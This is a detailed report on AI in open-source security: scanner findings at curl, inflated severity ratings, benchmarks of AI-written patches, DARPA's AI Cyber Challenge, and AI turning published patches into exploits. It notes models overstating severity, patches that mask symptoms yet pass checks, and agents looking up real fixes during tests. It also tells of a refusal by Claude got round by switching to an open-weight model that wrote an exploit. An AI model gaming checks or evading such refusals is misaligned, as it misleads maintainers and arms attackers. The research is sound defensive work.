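Since 26 October, curl has had reporters post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. Many researchers already use AI after each release to look for mistakes in the latest fixes, and they could now find those mistakes before the release.

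Attackers can read the tracker too. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that a confirmed flaw may be visible there for several weeks before users can install a release with the fix. This lengthens the patch gap for curl's less dangerous flaws, which make up nearly all of its flaws. Stenberg acknowledges this drawback but sees no way to avoid it. The project also considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but if it refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and get one from somebody else.

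Large numbers of AI findings don't always overwhelm a project. AISLE's engineers also used AI on curl, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found there. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports only good experiences with them. AISLE's staff worked closely with the maintainers and took on some of the work their findings created by writing several dozen changes to curl themselves.

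### Bugs, vulnerabilities and severity

Curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, at the end of October. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, about as many reports as it got in three months in 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
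| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, following the advice would have introduced the very vulnerability that the finding warned about.

As with the Firefox reports, the scanner's precision depends on what counts as a success. Of its 45 curl findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only five were vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, working from an incomplete count, thought that curl's verdicts cast doubt on Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate. The two results are hard to compare, because the outside firms mostly checked findings that looked severe, while the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. The curl result is better evidence about the unchecked candidates, many of which may also be minor. If they resemble the curl findings, most are real bugs but few are vulnerabilities.

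Stenberg says that many AI findings involve combinations of options that no real application would use. The model can prove that the program misbehaves, but no user is in danger. Ordinary bugs still take time to fix, and eleven that the scanner found were unfixed when Stenberg published the results on 18 November.

AI systems also overstate the severity of real vulnerabilities. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but rated only 1,094 of these high or critical, so they gave almost a third of the real flaws a lower rating than the model had. The gap was larger in an analysis that VulnCheck cited and Cornelißen repeats. Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

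An inflated rating can make maintainers put off more important work. The rating also affects Anthropic's deadlines, which from January 2027 will be shorter for high and critical flaws than for others. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a rating, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's unless there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

But maintainers' ratings aren't neutral either. Curl has raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, because each one requires an advisory and creates work for everyone who uses curl. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Maintainers who are short of time have a reason to rate flaws lower, while companies that sell AI searches for vulnerabilities benefit from higher ratings.

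### Attempts to reduce the workload

The simplest remedy is to ask for a proof of concept with every report, which saves time when the doubt is whether the flaw exists. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done" for an engineer, because the engineer can verify it at once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). A proof of concept helps much less with judging severity. The 45 findings that curl received came with demonstrations, but the maintainers still had to decide that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities.

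Another approach is to let maintainers choose whether to receive findings that no person has checked. Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October because it could not find enough people to check everything, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that join get free, repeated scans, and AI agents check the findings before Anthropic sends them. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply unless Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process.

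Anthropic tested an early version by having professional testers examine 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. The testers judged 85 ready to report. Another 11 were real but duplicated known flaws or other findings, and one was invalid. Because 99% were real, AI agents may already be able to replace people in the first step, reproducing the flaw, for flaws this severe. The agents were less reliable at spotting duplicates.

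Some projects have had good results in ordinary use. According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), a developer of wolfSSL, an encryption library, said that all but two of the project's 74 reports were valid and that five received CVE numbers. curl also had many valid reports but few published vulnerabilities. Stenberg was less satisfied and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

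Cornelißen makes three objections to the service. Anthropic's test covered only the most severe findings, although minor ones cause much of the work. The people who judged the findings were working for Anthropic. And the service helps the projects that need it least. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, it is meant for projects that can already keep up with confirmed high and critical reports. Projects without that capacity, such as a library that two volunteers maintain in the evenings, still have to wait until someone at Anthropic or a partner firm has time to check their findings.

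That restriction is sensible as long as unchecked reports create more work, but it gives the weakest projects the slowest service. It also matters for neglected code, where the large number of reports has already led Linux developers to delete features. An unchecked report can go unread indefinitely because it has no deadline and nobody follows it up.

Duplicates are a problem even within one company's findings. By early October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Cornelißen. On 2 November, the dashboard showed only 3,225 such reports. Anthropic explains that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings and that it had stopped counting the duplicates. Some maintainers had therefore probably received more than one report of the same flaw, which a better automatic check before sending would have prevented.

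In August 2026 Anthropic also created a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that its grants will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and designing software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, so it doesn't directly pay for more maintainers' time. No effect was visible by November, when the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in eight weeks, but such grants would need longer to show results.

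## How AI writes patches and how often they are right

Maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported, but AI systems can also write patches, often for a few dollars or less. Patches from the best systems nearly always stop the attack described in the bug report, but closer checks show that many of them are wrong.

### From a crash report to a proposed patch

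An AI system that repairs code usually starts with the source code, a proof of concept and a crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. It then works through these steps:

1. **Locate the cause.** The system traces back from the crash to the mistake that led to it, which may be in a different part of the program.
2. **Propose a change.** Most fixes are small. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, collected 920 real flaws, and the median fix edited seven lines in one file.
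3. **Rebuild the program.** If the patched code does not compile, the system reads the error message and tries again.
4. **Run the proof of concept again.** One run may not be enough, because some flaws cause a crash only some of the time.
5. **Run the project's existing tests.** These may reveal that the patch has broken something.
6. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** A programmer who forgot a check in one place may have forgotten it in others.
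7. **Submit the patch for review.** A maintainer decides whether to accept it.

Some systems skip the sixth step, and the first step is often the hardest. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied patches by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It included 92 flaws that the developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report. For 64% of these flaws, Codex still changed a listed function, and its patch stopped the proof of concept.

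### Why a patch is harder to check than an exploit

An exploit is easier to verify than a patch. If it reads a secret file, it works, and nobody needs to test it on other inputs. A patch must stop every input that triggers the flaw and preserve the program's proper behaviour on all other inputs, but ordinary tests can try only a few. *CWE-bench* therefore describes success in attack as "self-certifying" and says that success in defence is not.

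Shen and colleagues describe a patch for mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, that passed the obvious check but did not fix the cause of the bug. Mruby first translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a function receives 15 or more values, the translator should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes left 15 values unpacked. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the list and read memory it should not have.

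The crash happened while mruby was running the instructions, so the AI agent added a check there that the value really was a list. The developers corrected the number in the translator. The two patches have different effects:

| What the Ruby program does with 15 values | Before any patch | AI's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes part of a text (the proof of concept) | Reads the wrong memory | No crash | Works |
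| Changes part of a list | Reads the wrong memory | Reads the wrong memory | Works |
| Changes part of a text, and the first value happens to be a list | Uses the wrong values | Uses the wrong values | Works |

An attacker could get around the AI's patch by changing a list instead of a text. Both patches would pass a test that ran only the proof of concept.

A patch can also stop a crash but reject valid input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, whose range() function crashed when it received a number and an empty list. A cautious patch could prevent the crash by rejecting any call in which either value is not text. But it would also reject range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text '0' to a number. This patch and the developers' own fix both pass PHP's older tests, and only a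 test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of automated repair was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges containing 54 million lines of C and Java code. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

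According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the models could not recall a published fix. In some challenges the systems had to search a whole project, and in others only a recent change. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two, and teams could earn seven more by correctly linking their findings. Later submissions earned fewer points, and wrong ones lost points. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of concept, so a patch that blocked only one input was less likely to score.

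In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Together, the teams therefore patched about 80% of the flaws they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA originally announced 77% and 61% for the final because it had counted 70 planted flaws, and later corrected the total.

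DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could also be a proof of concept, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a set of linked findings, so $152 is not the cost of a patch. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. This overstates the cost of one patch, because it includes the search for flaws and several teams often patched the same flaw.

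The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA at first counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 393 points. Trail of Bits had 219 and Theori 211. Much of the gap came from differences in reliability. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and its test files filled about a terabyte of disk space. This probably crashed the systems of both runners-up. Theori also lost second place because only 32% of its patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, conclude that a system applying standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

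Some entrants did find similar mistakes. One function in the network tool shadowsocks contained five copies of the same error, and three systems patched copies for which they had no proof of concept. But seven of the Java flaws were not patched by any team. Four of these were infinite loops, which make a program hang instead of crash and so give little sign of where the mistake is.

All seven finalists released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in important software. But the systems were built for large cloud budgets, and small projects have trouble running them. *OSS-CRS* (2026), an effort to adapt them for ordinary open-source work, warns that running one system without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

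General coding agents have since overtaken the contest systems. Shen and colleagues gave the top three contest systems newer models and tested them on 213 flaws. Team Atlanta's system solved 48%, Trail of Bits' 43% and Theori's 30%, while Codex, a general coding agent, solved 59% using one of the same models. This is partly because the contest systems contain workarounds for weaker models. For example, one component of Team Atlanta's system allows a patch to change only a single function, even if fixing the flaw requires changes elsewhere.

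### CodeMender and the repair systems of 2026

Google regularly uses CodeMender, an AI agent that fixes reported flaws and can also rewrite code to remove whole classes of them. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The largest project had 4.5 million lines of code.

Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached CodeMender's patches to its reports of memory flaws in C and C++ projects. CodeMender, an AI agent, explores several possible causes in parallel, then checks that its patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). For now, Google's engineers also review proposed patches before maintainers see them. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code.

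OSS-Fuzz is a favourable starting point because fuzzing provides an input that triggers each flaw. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches from other sources have taken up more of maintainers' time than they saved, but do not say how many of CodeMender's patches maintainers accept. It is therefore hard to judge whether Google has avoided this problem. Google also offers CodeMender to business customers as a managed service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

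Academic systems have improved too. *Prism* (2026) fixed 77 of 92 flaws (84%) from the AI Cyber Challenge. It fixed 62% of the 21 flaws for which the crash report did not list the place that needed fixing.

In CWE-bench, agents must find planted flaws as well as patch them, and the patches must block hidden exploits and preserve the program's functions. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of attempts at an average cost of $1.85, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58% at an average cost of $0.04. With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 produced at least one correct patch for 79% of the tasks, but a maintainer of real software would have no hidden tests to help choose among the four patches.

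### How many passing patches are correct

Four studies measured how many patches pass the basic checks and how many of them survive a stricter one:

| Study | Agent | Passes basic checks | Passes the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 63 planted flaws | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 52% |
| Team Atlanta, the same 63 flaws | Best of ten agents in February 2026 | about 89% | about 71% |
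| Le and colleagues, 112 real flaws | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |
| Shen and colleagues, 213 adapted real flaws | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |

In the first two studies, security experts read the patches. Le and colleagues used tests that the software's developers had written for the real fix. Shen and colleagues tried many other inputs that triggered the flaw, and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

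A project's existing tests are a weak safeguard. In Le and colleagues' study, about 95% of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 passed them, but only 61% passed the developers' new tests.

Little of the gap seems to come from strict checks rejecting patches that solve the problem in a different but reasonable way. Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs, and none had fixed the flaw. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found 145 wrong patches among those that had passed the automatic checks, and the reviewers disagreed about only four.

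The 59% may still be too low for flaws in general, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions in the crash report. Other benchmarks probably give scores that are too high, since models may have seen the published fixes. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches for an older set of well-known flaws were extremely similar to the developers' own. Le and colleagues saw agents look up the real fix on the internet or in the project's history when the test setup allowed it.

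Team Atlanta's reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by fault, sometimes listing one patch under several. The most common fault, with 55 cases, was changing the program's normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch hid the symptom, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. In one Wireshark challenge, many agents wrote patches that still relied on a length supplied by the packet's sender, the kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed.

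Newer models do better. Le and colleagues ran three Claude models in the same setup:

| Model | Stops the proof of concept | Passes the developers' tests | Share of apparent successes that fail those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 48% | 43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% | 33% |

Spending more on the same model helps much less. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per flaw, its success rate rose only from 59% to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent they tested.

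Better checking also makes patches more accurate. The most accurate systems in the AI Cyber Challenge tried each patch against several proofs of concept, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. For two of the leading systems, 16 to 21% of submitted patches were wrong, compared with 38 to 46% of simpler agents' patches that passed the basic checks. Team Atlanta also had a model choose among patches from different agents. The chosen patches were usually at least as good as those of the best single agent, and using more than three candidates helped little.

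### New flaws and the cost of review

In the AI Cyber Challenge experiments, one AI patch introduced a new fault by making part of an encoding function unreachable. Another removed the line that released memory after use, so the program would gradually use more and more memory. Trail of Bits' system stopped a crash in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

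AI-written patches seem to introduce new memory errors fairly rarely. In Shen and colleagues' tests, about 96% of results had none on harmless inputs. This measure would not detect other flaws, such as a missing permission check. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 ordinary programming tasks in which Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. That model is far behind current ones, so the ratio is weak evidence about patches written today.

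A wrong patch can be worse than no patch if it leads the maintainer to close the report while attackers can still exploit the flaw. Someone therefore has to check the patches, which now costs much more than writing them. Zhang and colleagues paid about $120 in model fees for Claude Code's patches to the 63 planted flaws, but checking the patches by hand took a person-week.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, reports a similar imbalance. In its test, Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, 47% less than Claude Opus 5, but the test also created about $7,800 worth of human review. The software worked after 87% of the attempts, but only 37% produced a secure result, and a reviewer had to read every patch to identify those. At that rate, a reviewer reads almost three patches for each secure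 one. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in the problem, but the reasoning holds for any team that cannot check security automatically.

Review should take less time as the share of correct patches rises, but even if nine patches in ten are right, a maintainer still has to check them all to find the wrong ones. A maintainer who knows the code may be able to check a seven-line change quickly, but neglected code may have nobody who knows it well enough to check a patch.

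### The same models as finders, attackers and repairers

Comparing separate studies of attack and defence can mislead, because one study may use harder flaws than the other. Three projects instead tested how well the same AI agents could find, patch, and exploit or demonstrate the same set of flaws.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the exploiting and patching tasks, the agents received a description of the flaw. With up to three attempts, they achieved these success rates:

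| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Five agents the researchers built | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |

Finding flaws was much harder, and the best agent succeeded in only 12.5% of cases. Patching looks easiest in the first three rows, but the tools around the model made a large difference. The same Claude model exploited 67.5% of the flaws and patched at most 60% when run in the researchers' own agent, but exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5% in Claude Code. Claude Code and Codex have special tools for editing code, which probably helped with patches.

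The test also accepted a patch if it stopped one exploit and the application still passed its checks. In Shen and colleagues' study, checking patches only against the proof of concept inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. If the inflation were the same here, the patching score for Codex with o3 would fall from 90% to about 49%, almost the same as its exploit score. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies cover different kinds of flaws, but defenders' apparent advantage could come largely from more lenient marking of patches.

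CyberGym-E2E, published in June 2026, tested agents on 920 flaws and likewise found that they often succeeded at patching but had trouble finding flaws and producing proofs of concept. It also ran tests written by the projects' developers, but did not try other inputs that trigger the same flaw.

The result was different for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) tested agents on 117 serious flaws and found that they were better at exploiting the flaws than at finding or patching them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploits, up from 33% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenAI says agents did best at exploiting because an attacker has a clear goal, which is to keep trying until the money is gone. Agents searching for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, and agents writing patches struggled to remove subtle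 flaws without breaking the contract.

These results do not show that newer models have moved the advantage from patching to exploiting. EVMbench used newer models than BountyBench, but it also used a different kind of software, in which the success of an attack is unusually easy to measure. CyberGym-E2E came out later and still found patching easier than producing a proof of concept, which is usually easier than producing a full exploit.

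Finding flaws was a weak point in all three projects. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the original benchmark's conclusion that discovery was "the primary bottleneck". Discovery has probably improved the most since then. In BountyBench, the best agent of early 2025 found a flaw in one in eight cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 both found and repaired the planted flaws in two thirds of its attempts at CWE-bench. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but for the newest models, finding a flaw is no longer so clearly harder than fixing it correctly.

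## How AI turns a known flaw into a working exploit

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn that knowledge into a working attack, but AI systems can now do it in hours for some flaws.

### Why a patch helps attackers

An attacker finds the flaw by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one does not, the old one probably mishandles messages that state a false length. For open-source software, the attacker can read the changed lines, often before users can install the new version. Companies such as Microsoft publish only compiled programs, which lack the names and comments that make source code readable, so the attacker must first work out what the code does.

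Knowing where the flaw is does not yet give an attacker control of anything. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the remaining work on a browser flaw into five stages:

1. Run the faulty code.
2. Trigger the flaw, for example by making the program crash.
3. Read or change memory in a controlled way, but only inside a walled-off area.
4. Reach the rest of the program's memory.
5. Make the program run the attacker's own instructions.

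Software makers build in defences against the later stages. For example, a program may put its data at random addresses each time it starts, so an attacker does not know where the data is. Many flaws that easily crash a program are therefore very hard to use for anything else.

Turning a known flaw into a working exploit used to take time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and that a public exploit for the 2023 flaw Citrix Bleed took about two weeks. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. A system owner who needed three weeks to install a patch therefore often finished before an exploit appeared. Few people could write such exploits, so those who could had good reason to concentrate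 on the most valuable targets.

### Anthropic's N-day study

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone. They chose 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript from web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel. The Firefox patches shipped in February and March 2026. The Windows flaws dated from January and February, after the models' training data ended. Each Windows flaw let someone with an ordinary account gain higher rights.

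For each Firefox flaw, the model received the source code changes, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and runnable copies of the engine before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the original bug report and the test Mozilla's programmers wrote for the fix, which might have revealed how to trigger the flaw. For Windows, the model received the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's short public notice, a reconstruction of the old code and a comparison of the functions in the two versions. The models had no internet access and worked without human help.

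Claude Mythos Preview did best on both sets:

| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to trigger all of these | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits by the next-best model, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

To count as a success, a Firefox exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and it had to fail on the patched version. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary account full control of a fresh machine. An AI grader then reran the exploit, read its code and checked that it used the intended flaw.

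The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so an attacker who tried only once would often wait longer or fail. Mythos Preview was fairly consistent at triggering flaws, the step before exploiting them. In a separate test with 50 attempts per flaw, it triggered seven of the 18 flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

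Mozilla had put the fix for the first exploited flaw in its public source code 18 days before it released Firefox 148. An attacker with this model could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could get the fix. The researchers did not do this themselves, because they used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. But the delay was typical, with a median of 19 days across the 18 patches.

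The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. At that price, an attacker can afford to target a much smaller group of unpatched machines than when an exploit took a specialist several weeks.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such requests. The Firefox exploits also ran against the JavaScript engine alone, without the full browser's additional barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits got past the kernel's protections but were useful only to someone who already had an account on the machine. The study did not cover finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection.

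Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but their study is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with a model like Mythos Preview. The model exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set, and it worked in a test environment that experts had built. A beginner would also have needed access to the model, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners.

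### Other tests of exploit writing

Success rates vary a great deal with the information the agent receives and the defences it faces:

| Test | What the agent received | Defences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, patch and short description | All on | Mythos Preview: 18 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Source code, description and an input that triggers the flaw | Off | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 |
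| CyberBinGym | Old and new compiled programs only | Standard hardening off | GPT-5.6: 20 of 100 |

ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google has hardened heavily. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even though patches exist. Eight publicly available models regularly crashed the engine, but only GPT-5.5 then ran its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 when it includes runs in which the test software gave the model reminders. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and ExploitBench's developers verified the results.

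One of these exploits surprised Lee. It used a plan that Lee and the person who wrote the first exploit for that flaw had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the published ones depended on luck. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one try before someone notices.

Agents in ExploitGym had two hours to exploit each flaw in V8, Linux and many other programs. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took a simulated $35 million, but such totals depend heavily on a few contracts that hold large sums.

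The newest of these tests is also independent of the AI companies. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents compiled programs from before and after a fix, with no source code and no description of the flaw. The programs came from 53 open-source projects. Picking out the fix was hard because an update often contains many other changes: the median difference between the two versions was about 1,000 lines of source code. The results in November were:

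| Agent | Triggered the flaw | Exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the patch helped. On 20 of the tasks, Codex exploited 10% of the programs with only the old version and 25% when it also had the patch. The difference is only three tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But records of the attempts show that the patch sometimes led Codex straight to a usable flaw and sometimes made it drop a useless one.

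The researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections against memory attacks, and Codex then exploited only two. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt at the same program. A stronger model may also get past such defences more often, as Mythos Preview did in V8. Still, a protection that blocks most exploits helps even when the owner has not installed a patch or no patch exists.

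The strongest models in these tests were under their makers' control. Open-weight models matter because their developers cannot withdraw them or block requests. These models used to be far weaker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) summarises an early experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws, while the open-source models exploited none. By August 2026, an open-weight model could exploit at least one simple flaw with very little information.

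### The rumour case

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain software written in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, he worked on a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. The flaw let an attacker read files outside the folder a server was meant to share. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the OCaml security team received the report on 11 August, and the proposed fix became public on 14 August for other developers to review.

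About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website began to receive attempted attacks of this kind. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. The timing suggests this but doesn't prove it, because attackers have long used automatic scanners to try this well-known trick on all kinds of websites.

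Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence. Claude Fable refused to look for the flaw, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that knowing "roughly what it was about" was enough, and that an attack would have been possible well before the public patch.

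This was a single flaw of a simple, familiar type in a library with public source code. An attacker who heard that Firefox had a memory flaw would still have millions of lines to search and several defences to overcome. But a hint reduces the search a lot. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took many runs because nobody knew which one would succeed. Someone who knows which component has a flaw, and what type it is, can direct every run at that component.

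### What this does to embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw or its importance secret until users can get a fix. Some projects prepare the whole fix in private. Daniel Stenberg explains that curl also warns the makers of Linux distributions in advance so that they can offer the new version soon after the announcement, but the distributions' mailing list does not accept warnings more than ten days ahead. Other projects, including much of Linux, publish the fix at once but keep quiet about its importance, relying on outsiders not to notice it among many ordinary changes.

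AI threatens the second method most directly, because reading every change takes little effort with AI. Dirty Frag shows how fragile the method had become. Hyunwoo Kim told a closed list of Linux security engineers about the danger and publicly shared a patch that didn't mention it. Someone else noticed the patch, understood what it was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. It is not known whether that person used AI.

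For *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), Jeff Kaufman asked three AI models whether a Linux change looked like a security fix. All three identified it as one straight away. When he gave them only the changed code, without the explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro classed it as definitely a security fix, GPT-5.5 as probably one, and Claude Opus 4.7 as probably not one. Kaufman asked each model only once and included no changes unrelated to security for comparison, so the test does not show how many false alarms an attacker would get.

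Keeping the fix private avoids this problem, but someone else may still find the flaw. Nine hours after Kim reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws, another researcher reported it independently. In the RAND data from before AI, others found and published less than 1% of a stockpile's flaws within 90 days. If the chance of an outsider finding a particular flaw were instead 1% a day, it would be about 60% over a 90-day embargo, 26% over 30 days and 7% over a week.

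A long embargo also gives more people time to reveal something by accident. The security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in PHP on 24 August 2026, which it had found with the help of AI. PHP's security team acknowledged the report four weeks later and planned to release patches for this flaw and another on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online without technical details, according to the PHP Foundation's account, which Willison quotes. PHP announced the coming release early and brought it forward by a day. Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of its exploit, which helped others to write their own before the patches came out. Some attackers had started exploiting the flaws even earlier, on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). They may have heard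 about the flaws or found them independently.

Withholding the details of a flaw after a patch seems to help very little. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber (2026) reported that it had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an attack on the website software WordPress for $25. It withheld the details over a weekend so that site owners could update. Meanwhile, two other teams worked out the full attack, and public exploit code began to appear within hours of the patch, as Searchlight Cyber later wrote. This supports Project Zero's decision to stop withholding details for 30 days after a patch, at least for popular open-source software. Withholding a finished exploit still delays less skilled attackers somewhat, but owners can't count on having a month to update.

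Kaufman therefore favours very short embargoes, and expects AI to help defenders finish fixes quickly enough for such embargoes to be useful. But a short embargo leaves less time to test the patch and gives Linux distributors less time to prepare. Some paperwork has also become slower. The maintainer of the file-copying program rclone says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two to three days, so fixes go out before they have one.

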